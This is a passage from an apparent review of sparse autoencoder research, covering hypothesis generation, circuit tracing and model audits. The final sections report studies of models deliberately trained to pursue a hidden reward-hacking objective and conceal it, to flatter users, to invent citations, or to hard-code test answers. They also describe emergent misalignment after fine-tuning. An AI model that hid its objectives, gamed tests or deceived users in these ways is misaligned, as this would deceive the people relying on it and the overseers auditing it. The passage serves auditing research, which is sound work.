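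In the last step, GPT-4o-mini labeled each held-out headline as fitting this description or not, without access to the feature values or the clicks. It did the same for the other 19 descriptions, and the researchers fitted one regression to predict clicks from all 20 sets of labels. Surprise was still a significant predictor, as were 14 of the other concepts.

The separation score is the average outcome for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. For surprise it was 0.16, meaning that headlines with the concept won about 16 percentage points more often. The score does not measure how many more clicks they got, because a narrow win counts as much as a large one. The AUC for surprise alone was 0.56, only a little better than guessing, and all 20 concepts together reached 0.69. References to photographs or images had a higher separation score (0.26) but an AUC of just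 0.51, presumably because few headlines contain them.

### Topic models, phrases and direct prompting

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups texts into topics by their embeddings, and a language model then names the topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome, has a language model describe the network's units, and keeps the descriptions that improve the prediction. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples, then uses the examples those hypotheses predict incorrectly to generate new hypotheses.

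Besides the headlines, the tests used 200,000 Yelp restaurant reviews, where the outcome was the star rating, and 114,000 passages from speeches in the US Congress of 2005 to 2007, where it was the speaker's party. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per data set. The table shows how many were significant on held-out texts, as well as the running time for the speeches and their cost at January 2025 prices.

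| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total of 60 | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | 15 hours | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | 9.6 hours | $11.02 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC are expensive because they have a language model check every hypothesis against every training text. The comparison therefore limited them to 20,000 training texts per data set, which is still more than either method used in its own published experiments. An SAE computes all its feature values for a text in a single step that takes little compute, so HypotheSAEs needs a language model only for the few features it selects. Generating one description per feature instead of three lowered its cost on the speeches to $0.15, and 14 of the 20 hypotheses were significant.

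There are fewer separate findings than significant hypotheses because some of the hypotheses overlap. Six of the 15 for Yelp are about bad service or the behaviour of staff, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management". With 10,000 held-out reviews, closely related concepts can each add enough to a regression to be significant. The list for headlines also has two hypotheses about surprise.

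HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, accounting for 78% of their variation compared with 76%. Movva and colleagues argue that HypoGeniC's best hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall experience, nearly restate the rating. The objection is fair, but it also applies to some hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, such as extreme enthusiasm. A restaurant owner would learn more from HypotheSAEs' more specific hypotheses, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

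The conference version of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* adds human ratings. Three researchers in computational science judged the significant hypotheses for the headlines and the speeches. By majority vote, they rated 24 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs helpful, 29 interpretable, and 23 both. BERTopic came second, with 7 of its 11 significant hypotheses rated both helpful and interpretable. These success rates are 77% and 64%, so HypotheSAEs found more good hypotheses mostly because it produced more significant ones.

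Movva and colleagues also checked whether their hypotheses added anything to earlier findings about the same data. For the speeches, they used a list of 300 two- and three-word phrases that economists had identified as typical of one party. Counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. HypotheSAEs proposed 100 hypotheses in this test, of which 33 were significant, and adding those 33 to the phrase counts raised the AUC to 0.74. The new concepts are also easier to interpret. The phrase "oil companies" is typical of Democrats, but you can't tell from the phrase alone whether they are praising or attacking the companies. The matching hypothesis describes criticism of the oil industry.

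The headline comparison used five hypotheses that Batista and Ross had developed with language models in *Words that work* (2024). These had an AUC of 0.59, and adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70. Fifteen more predictors would usually raise the AUC somewhat, so the better evidence is that each of the 15 stayed significant when the regression included the earlier five. But Batista and Ross also tested some of their hypotheses on more than 5,000 social media posts. That is a stronger check than using held-out headlines from the same website, because it tests whether a pattern exists elsewhere.

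### How much of the success is due to the SAE

HypotheSAEs could have outperformed its rivals because of its careful descriptions or some other part of the procedure, rather than the SAE. To test this, the researchers replaced the SAE features with other numbers and kept the rest of the procedure the same. One version selected 20 of the raw embedding's 1,536 numbers. Another first compressed the embedding with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. A third trained a network with a layer of 20 units to predict the outcome.

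| Source of candidates | Significant hypotheses (of 60) | Average predictive score | Agreement of descriptions with candidates (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 45 | 0.717 | 0.836 |
| Raw embedding | 30 | 0.706 | 0.545 |
| PCA | 23 | 0.697 | 0.547 |
| Network with 20 units | 27 | 0.699 | 0.640 |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of texts matching the description that activate the candidate, with recall, the share of activating texts that match the description. The SAE made the most difference here. Its features were much easier to describe accurately, but only very slightly better at prediction. The raw embedding produced 30 significant hypotheses, already more than NLParam's 24, so some of the advantage in the main comparison did not come from the SAE. The increase from 30 to 45 is a fair estimate of what the SAE added.

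The researchers also tested HypotheSAEs on data where the right answers were known. They took Wikipedia articles and congressional bills that people had sorted into topics, labeled every text from a few chosen topics 1 and the rest 0, and checked how well each method identified the chosen topics. HypotheSAEs did best on eight of nine measures, although its lead over BERTopic was sometimes small. With five Wikipedia topics, it identified episodes of *The Simpsons* almost perfectly (F1 of 0.92). But it proposed "a historical battle" for a topic that covered only battles since 1800, and its F1 there was only 0.36.

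### Why a separate labeller helps

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 headlines mention surprise and win 62% of the time, while the other 800 win 47% of the time. The true difference is 15 percentage points. Suppose also that an unreliable feature fires on only 100 of the headlines that mention surprise and on 50 of the others. If its mistakes are unrelated to clicks, headlines that activate it win 57% of the time and the rest win about 49%. This difference of only 8 points may still be enough for the regression to select the feature. Once a language model has labelled every headline for surprise, researchers can measure the full 15-point difference without using the feature.

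The same step catches bad descriptions. If the feature responds to animal rescues but GPT-4o describes it as surprise, the labels will mark surprise, and the hypothesis will fail unless surprise itself predicts clicks.

Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how far a feature and its description can differ. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1,

|S(concept) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − q) / r

S is the absolute value of the separation score. The number q is the smaller of two shares: the share of texts with the concept that activate the feature, and the share of texts activating the feature that have the concept. The number r is the smaller of the share of all texts that lack the concept and the share of all texts that don't activate the feature. When the concept and the feature's activations are both rare, r is close to 1, so an accurate description of a predictive feature must also be predictive.

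This guarantee is weak for typical features. If q is 0.84 and both the concept and the feature occur in 10% of texts, the limit is 0.16/0.9, or about 0.18. A feature with a separation of 0.16, like the score for surprise, could then have a description that predicts nothing. The worst case is rare in practice, but the guarantee can't replace the test on held-out labels.

The wording of a feature's description affects how well it predicts an outcome. In an experiment on Yelp reviews, Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions for each of 20 features and compared the most accurate with the least accurate. The most accurate set accounted for 76% of the variation in ratings and the least accurate for 61%. For one feature, the most accurate description was about disputes over billing or refunds, which predicted ratings. The least accurate was about a restaurant's attempts to respond to a problem,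 which did not, so a researcher who had seen only that description would have dropped a useful feature.

### Missed concepts, chance and causes

Labelling can't recover a concept that was lost at an earlier step. On the headlines, predicting clicks from all 288 SAE features gave an AUC 0.08 lower than predicting them from the original embeddings, so the SAE had lost some relevant information. A larger SAE didn't help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it. On the speeches, the loss occurred only when the researchers cut the 4,096 features to 20, which suggests that the discarded features could have supplied many more hypotheses.

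The labeller also makes mistakes, and these can be correlated with the outcome. A restaurant review usually reveals whether the writer was happy. If GPT-4o-mini applies the label "dishonest practices" more readily to angry reviews than to friendly ones, dishonesty will seem to predict low ratings more strongly than it does. Held-out data don't fix this, because the labeller would make the same mistakes there. Having people label a sample of the texts would be a better check.

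Testing many hypotheses makes false discoveries more likely. If 20 independent concepts have no relation to the outcome, testing each at the usual 5% level produces at least one false discovery 64% of the time. Movva and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests, so each hypothesis had to be significant at the 0.25% level. The search through 288 features needs no further correction because it used only the training pairs. This is no longer true if researchers look at the held-out results, change the SAE or the outcome, and try again.

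*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) extends formal testing from a short list of concepts to a very large set. It takes the concepts from an SAE trained on separate text and applies statistical methods designed for many simultaneous tests. The choice of concepts is therefore independent of the data used to test them, though the SAE may lack concepts specific to those data.

None of these steps shows that a concept causes the outcome. In the congressional data, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was one of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker, with a separation of 0.30. Republicans controlled both chambers in those years, and the phrase is part of running the day's business, so it probably reflects which party was in charge more than what Republicans believe. If so, the phrase would predict Democratic speakers in a Congress controlled by Democrats, and an analysis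 that pooled both periods might find no link.

Researchers can reduce this problem by controlling for circumstances they know matter. In HypotheSAEs, the features exist before the selection step, which can use any statistical model. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) uses this to select features while accounting for variables the researcher specifies, which here could be the majority party. The method still can't account for a variable that nobody thought of or measured.

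The headline data are better than most for causal inference because Upworthy assigned headlines to visitors at random, so a difference in clicks between two headlines is an effect of the headlines. But the headlines may differ in length, tone and subject as well as in surprise, and the regression controls only for the other 19 concepts. To isolate the effect of surprise, researchers would have to write pairs of headlines that differ as little as possible except in surprise, and assign those to visitors at random.

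### What human preference data reward

The same approach can show what people reward when they judge chatbots. Developers train chat models partly on preference data, in which people compare two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. Developers may want models to learn helpfulness from this data, but people may be choosing answers for other reasons. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs to look for the properties of answers that people respond to.

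*What's In My Human Feedback?* distinguishes the preferences a data set can measure from those people express in it. If both answers in nearly every pair had headings, for example, the data would reveal little about whether people like headings. Across seven data sets, the paper finds that a small number of describable features account for most of black-box models' success in predicting people's choices. What people prefer varies widely. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study with six data sets, puts the number of concepts at only five to ten, including an answer in several paragraphs with headers.

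A short list of concepts predicts most of the choices, so developers can realistically inspect it before training. But they can't tell from the list why people made those choices. People might like headers, or they might like thorough answers, which tend to have headers. If they like thoroughness, a model trained on their choices could still learn to add headers to a poor answer.

### Comparing what models write

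In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a published SAE with 65,536 features instead of training a new one for each data set. They pass texts through Llama 3.3 70B and the SAE, and record each feature's highest value in each text. This gives every text a long list of described properties. The texts can come from any source, including models whose activations are not public.

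One method for comparing two sets of texts counts how often each feature fires in each set and ranks the differences. It then generates new descriptions for the top 200 features, uses a language model to condense them into at most ten hypotheses, and uses a language model to judge whether each text fits each hypothesis. In a comparison of responses to 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than nine other leading models (by 20 percentage points) and more often invited further interaction (by 46 points).

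Another finding is closer to a discovery, because researchers had no obvious reason to look for it. LLaVA-Next is a model for images and text whose language part began as the chatbot Vicuna-7B. It inserted stray words such as "nobody" into its answers more often than Vicuna did, by 8.6 points. A researcher who suspected this could have counted the words without an SAE.

Jiang and colleagues compared the SAE with language models that read pairs of answers and proposed differences. The SAE's hypotheses had larger confirmed differences on average, and the language models cost two to eight times as much. However, the SAE method ranks properties by this kind of difference, which gives it an advantage on this measure. The language models tended to propose broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning, which may be less frequent but more important. The judge also tested the hypotheses on the same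 answers used to generate them. With 1,000 prompts, a gap of 46 points is too large to be chance, but small differences would need to be confirmed on new prompts.

They also searched for pairs of properties that occur together unexpectedly. Their measure is normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i)p(j))] / (−ln p(i, j))

Here p(i) and p(j) are the shares of texts in which two features fire, and p(i, j) is the share in which both do. The value is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only fire together. If each fires on 2% of texts and both fire on 1%, it is 0.70. Features for "dog" and "pet" would score highly because their meanings are related, so the researchers kept only pairs whose descriptions have little in common.

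As a test, Jiang and colleagues hid a few texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, in a set of 1,000. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model that read all the texts found them in some runs but not others, depending on the order of the texts. Searching this way can produce chance findings, because 61,521 described features form about 1.9 billion pairs. To check for this, they had a language model relabel the texts for a sample of the SAE method's pairs from real data. These pairs held up better than those proposed by a language model or a topic model.

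One such search found an unintended pattern in the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model. Math prompts in a particular format had answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct", and the trained model had learned to use the phrase when given that format. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in the data alone, because the researchers could confirm the effect in the model's behaviour.

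In *BehaviorBox* (2025), Lindia Tjuatja and Graham Neubig use an SAE to find differences between models that are too narrow to show up in average scores over a whole data set. Their method finds groups of words in similar contexts, such as "were" in "if you were", that one model gives higher probability than another does.

### Stronger language models and broader features

A language model that could read a whole data set and name the concepts that predict the outcome would make much of the SAE pipeline unnecessary. The comparisons so far don't rule that out. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to describe its features. Jiang and colleagues mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model chosen for its low cost, and had to divide larger data sets into batches of 1,000 texts. Newer models can take in more text and reason better, so the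 SAE's lead over direct prompting may well be smaller now.

Better language models would also help the SAE methods, which depend on them for descriptions and labels. On Yelp, replacing features with described concepts reduced the explained variation in ratings by 6 percentage points, and a better model might recover some of that. The computational advantage of SAEs should last longer. Checking 100 hypotheses against 114,000 speeches takes 11.4 million judgments by a language model, while an SAE supplies thousands of feature values per speech in one pass. Testing the hypotheses on a sample of speeches avoids most of these judgments but may miss rare concepts.

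SAEs may also become better at finding predictive concepts. An SAE trained on single tokens often learns features for particular words or punctuation, but an outcome may depend on what a whole passage is about. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) average the activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens before training. One version of the SAE reconstructs the average it receives, and another predicts the average for a neighbouring chunk. Predicting a neighbouring chunk favours information that the two passages share over their exact wording.

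In a random sample of 1,000 features from the first version, 34.8% represented a stable concept that a simple surface pattern couldn't explain, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. After the researchers removed telltale words such as "wait", the first version found 66% of passages in which a model backtracks in its reasoning, while the token-level SAEs found less than 5%. In matching passages from the same document that had few words in common, the second version put the right passage among its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE.

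These results matter most for methods like Jiang and colleagues', which start from token-level features. HypotheSAEs has less to gain because it already encodes each text as a whole. More features for broad concepts would give researchers better candidates, but a feature can be meaningful without predicting clicks or ratings. Researchers would have to test the candidates on an outcome to learn whether they lead to better hypotheses.

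## Tracing what a language model computes

Researchers can also use features to explain how a language model gets from a prompt to its next word. They identify the features that were active along the way and the connections between them, and predict how altering them will change the output. Peng and colleagues cite this kind of tracing as the other main success of SAEs, though the features usually come from transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs.

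### Replacing part of the model

An SAE describes the activation at one point in a model. An MLP lies between that point and the next layer's features, and its neurons respond nonlinearly, so one feature's effect on a later one depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It can replace the MLP, which makes the connections between features much simpler.

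Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If a(k) is the list of feature values at layer k, and D(k→n) is the decoder from layer k to layer n, the predicted MLP output at layer n is

ŷ(n) = D(1→n)a(1) + D(2→n)a(2) + … + D(n→n)a(n)

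Training minimizes the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, has 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 are active per token. Its normalized reconstruction error is 21.7%.

To explain one output on one prompt, the researchers proceed roughly as follows:

1. Run the prompt through the model and record which transcoder features are active on each token.
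2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs, and at each layer and token add back the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. This difference is called an error node. Keep the attention patterns from the original run.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one, which is its value times the weight of the connection. A feature with value 3 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5.
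4. Remove the features and connections with little influence on the output, and group the remaining features that play similar roles.
5. Suppress or amplify a group in the original model and check whether the other features and the output change as expected.

The first four steps produce an attribution graph, a kind of wiring diagram for a single prompt. Without the error nodes, the replacement only roughly copies the original model. In an 18-layer research model, the two agreed on the most likely next token for only half of the test prompts, though the test excluded tokens that the original predicted very confidently. Adding the error nodes makes the match exact, but only because they supply whatever the transcoder misses, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the graph is right, and that evidence has to come from the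 fifth step.

### A rhyme before the line begins

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing word by word and combining rhyme and meaning only at the last word.

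In the graph traced back from "rabbit", features on the word "it" activated features for the rhyming sound. The rhyme features then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the second line had begun. The "rabbit" features fed other features that promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the original line, and suppressing them changed that part of the line to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the new line ended in the corresponding word 70% of the time. One injection of "rabbit" produced a line ending in "timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

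The 70% figure is not strong evidence of planning by itself, because amplifying a feature for "rabbit" could make that word more likely without any planning. The location of the effect is better evidence. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and amplified "green" at each token in turn, the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break, as expected if the model holds a candidate word there and uses it to write the line. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the transcoder lacks some of these features or the model doesn't always plan.

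### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is easier to study because the researchers could record each feature's value for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 and found two main paths in the graph. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. In the other, features for the rough sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for a sum near 92. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

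The intermediate "6 plus 9" feature is necessary because a single step cannot recognize a sum. Suppose a feature receives a contribution u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second, and is active when their total is above zero. For it to recognize sums of 5, it must be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature is then also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum is not 5. Features for particular combinations avoid this problem, much as a memorized addition table would.

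The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for a final 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Adding 9 to itself for the last digit and leaving the tens digit unchanged would give the same answer. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. There is better evidence that the two paths are separate, because suppressing the rough-size features likewise left the last-digit path intact.

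Lindsey and colleagues then looked for the "6 plus 9" feature in ordinary text and found it in places without a written addition problem. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the year of publication, 1995. Its last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is a good example of discovery, since a researcher studying arithmetic would have had little reason to look at citations.

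When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model gave the method taught in school, which is to add the last digits and carry the one. This explanation would not have revealed any of the computation described above.

### How far the accounts reach

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, their explanations capture only a small part of what the model computes. They present their cases as evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and acknowledge that the published ones are a biased selection. The couplet example shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can prepare a rhyme in advance, but not how often it does so.

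Some failures occur because the method keeps the attention patterns fixed, so it can't show why the model attends to one token and not another. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly picked option B. The graph linked this answer to a feature for the text after "(B)" but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Other failures come from reconstruction error. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

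The cross-layer transcoder can also leave out steps that the model takes. For a prompt about capitals, transcoders trained separately on each layer gave a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model does pass through those steps, the graph describes a different mechanism.

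Interventions reduce these doubts but don't remove them. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, which guards against fitting the explanation to the results. But they usually changed whole groups at once and picked the range of layers where the effect was largest. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the replacement model with the original more broadly, a change had similar effects in both models one layer later, but the effects differed more and more in the layers after that. The interventions are therefore better evidence for the broad outline of a mechanism than for its individual connections.

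Grouping features by hand also requires judgment. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The transcoder had learned narrower features instead of a single general one, and the researchers had to decide which to group. A study of how the same model tracks line length found that such a family of features lies along a curve.

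### Neurons instead of learned features

A transcoder takes a lot of compute to train and introduces errors of its own, so to be worth using, it should do better than the neurons already in the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons underrated neurons. Many used the output of the MLP, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons' own values. They also used a noisy method to estimate how much each unit matters.

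Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features from Llama Scope on a grammar task. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. Some sentences put another noun in between, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers ranked the units by their estimated effect, kept the top ones as the circuit, and set all the others to their average values. They measured two quantities:

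faithfulness = (C − B) / (M − B)

completeness = (R − B) / (M − B)

Here M is the whole model's preference for the correct verb, C is the preference with only the circuit intact, R with only the circuit removed, and B with everything removed. If M is 4, C is 3.6, R is 0.2 and B is 0, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05. The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

Using neuron values instead of MLP outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs trained on MLP outputs. It needs one backward pass through the model instead of the old method's ten. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures.

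This is strong evidence against assuming that a learned dictionary gives smaller circuits. But choosing between two forms of a verb is a narrow task, so Arora and colleagues also repeated one of the Claude case studies in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A model can name the capital of the state containing Dallas by first activating a representation of Texas and then one of Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had found features for these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the model's answer to Sacramento.

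In Llama, tracing identified 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched the earlier study. Changing the neurons' values altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons already knowing which steps to look for. The result shows that the same account can be given in terms of neurons, but it is weaker evidence about whether someone starting from neurons would have found it.

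In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features were near copies of single neurons, with closely matching encoder and decoder directions. These copies were rare in early layers but made up between 58% and 83% of all feature activations in the later layers of Gemma 3 models. Much of what a transcoder learns in later layers may therefore duplicate what the neurons already represent.

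The other comparisons are mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and added a small trained correction to their output. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but they had trained the correction partly on that measure, which may have favoured the neurons. Transcoders reconstructed the MLP output more accurately. When strongly active, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they were harder to interpret across their full range of activation.

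Transcoders were clearly better than neurons at detecting very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the text that most strongly activated each. The phrase appeared in the feature's text 75.6% of the time, but almost never in the neuron's. Neurons are thus a good first choice for tracing late layers because they take little compute, while a dictionary is better for finding narrow concepts. However, many of the dictionary features that don't match neurons differ between training runs.

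### Reading effects from weights

Whichever units researchers trace, they need to know what each one does. Automated interpretation describes a feature from texts that activate it, which can confuse the feature's cause with its effect. Ameisen and colleagues made this mistake when they first labelled a "6 plus 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5" because of what came next in the texts.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read a feature's role from the weights, without using any texts. To find which tokens should switch the feature on, they compare its encoder direction with the vectors that represent input tokens. To find which tokens it should promote, they compare its decoder direction with the weights that turn the final activation into predictions. A feature passes their test if its top tokens have similar spellings and vectors, and its effect is concentrated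 on a few tokens.

About a quarter of the features in two sizes of Gemma 2, averaged over layers, passed the test based on their effect on predictions. The share was high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle. Its size depends on the researchers' cut-offs, but the pattern across layers changed little when they used different ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, features mostly matched input tokens in early layers and output tokens in late layers. The two models probably differ because Gemma uses the same vectors for reading and predicting tokens, while Llama uses separate ones.

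To check their readings, Liu and Deng removed features on the texts that activated them most. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a feature that had passed changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature that had failed. Because they used each feature's strongest example, the result is better evidence of the effect a feature can have than of its usual effect.

A feature that fails the token test may still influence attention, the part of the computation that attribution graphs leave out. A token's query determines what it attends to, and its key determines how much attention it attracts. Liu and Deng projected decoder directions onto the weights that produce the next layer's queries and keys. If feature i contributes a vector q to a query and feature j contributes k to a key, their attention score is q · k / √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. They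 used these scores to pick out features that should focus attention on a few other features or attract it from many. Removing these features changed attention far more than removing comparable ones.

Weights alone can still be misleading, because some connect features that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked one feature's connections by weight, many of the strongest were hard to interpret or unrelated to the feature's meaning. More of the strongest connections made sense after the researchers accounted for how often the features were active together, which requires running the model on text.

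## Audits and comparisons of models

Tracing begins with an output that someone wants to explain. An auditor may not have one, because a model's harmful behaviors can go unnoticed until a user happens to enter a prompt that triggers them. SAEs might reveal such behaviors, but it is usually easier to question the model, search its training data, or compare its answers with those of an earlier version. The test for SAEs is therefore whether they find something that easier methods missed on the same model.

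### A hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published a blind audit of a language model they had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the objective.

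The audit provides only limited evidence that SAEs are useful. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, say that teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to the training data. That comparison doesn't isolate the value of the tools, because a team that can search the training data has a large advantage with or without an SAE. Some of the audit methods also didn't use the model's activations. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, which may reveal things the model has learned to hide when it speaks as the assistant. With only four teams, it is hard to isolate the contribution of any one tool.

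### AuditBench

People can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models to test it on. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods.

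The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

The SAE tool ran 50 general questions through the model and listed the 50 strongest features on each token. Because the lists were long and noisy, a language model kept only the tokens where the features shared a theme.

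With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second language model wrote many different text openings, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Some other tools that use activations did better, but none matched the best text-only tools.

SAEs did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. However, two of the text-only tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an example of a tool making a difference, and a gap this large could occur by chance among 56 models. The relevant features make chance a less likely explanation,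 but the SAE still did not find a behaviour that simpler methods missed.

In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. One active SAE feature concerned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating. A more capable auditor might have followed the clue, so the low scores partly reflect the agent's limitations.

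These results also reflect how this tool worked. Fifty general questions may never activate features for a behaviour that depends on a special context. One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and no tool that used activations helped the agent find this. The tool also reported the strongest features on each token, whether or not the training had changed them.

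Seth and Sankarapu give a reason to keep developing internal methods even if text-only tools perform better on such tests. A model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same test results as a model that never had it, so good behaviour in tests can't prove the objective is absent. AuditBench doesn't test this extreme case, because its models all show their behaviours in ordinary answers to suitable prompts. But an SAE can't prove absence either, since its dictionary may lack the relevant feature. Seth and Sankarapu say interpretability isn't yet mature enough to supply the missing evidence, and propose comparing models before and after training as one kind of evidence to develop.

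### Features that change during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller data set, and it sometimes has effects that one wouldn't expect from the data. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

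Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE to look for the cause. The team, from OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time of insecure code or bad advice. Their SAE had 2.1 million features and came from a middle layer of the model before any chat training. The search went roughly as follows:

1. Run 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and record the average value of every feature.
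2. Rank the features by how much their average rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these features, and keep those that most increase misaligned answers while no more than 10% of all answers become incoherent.
4. Steer the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction, and check that misalignment falls.
5. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly.

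Ten features remained. The one with the largest effect ranked only tenth by change in activity. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature, and it fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several others concern sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

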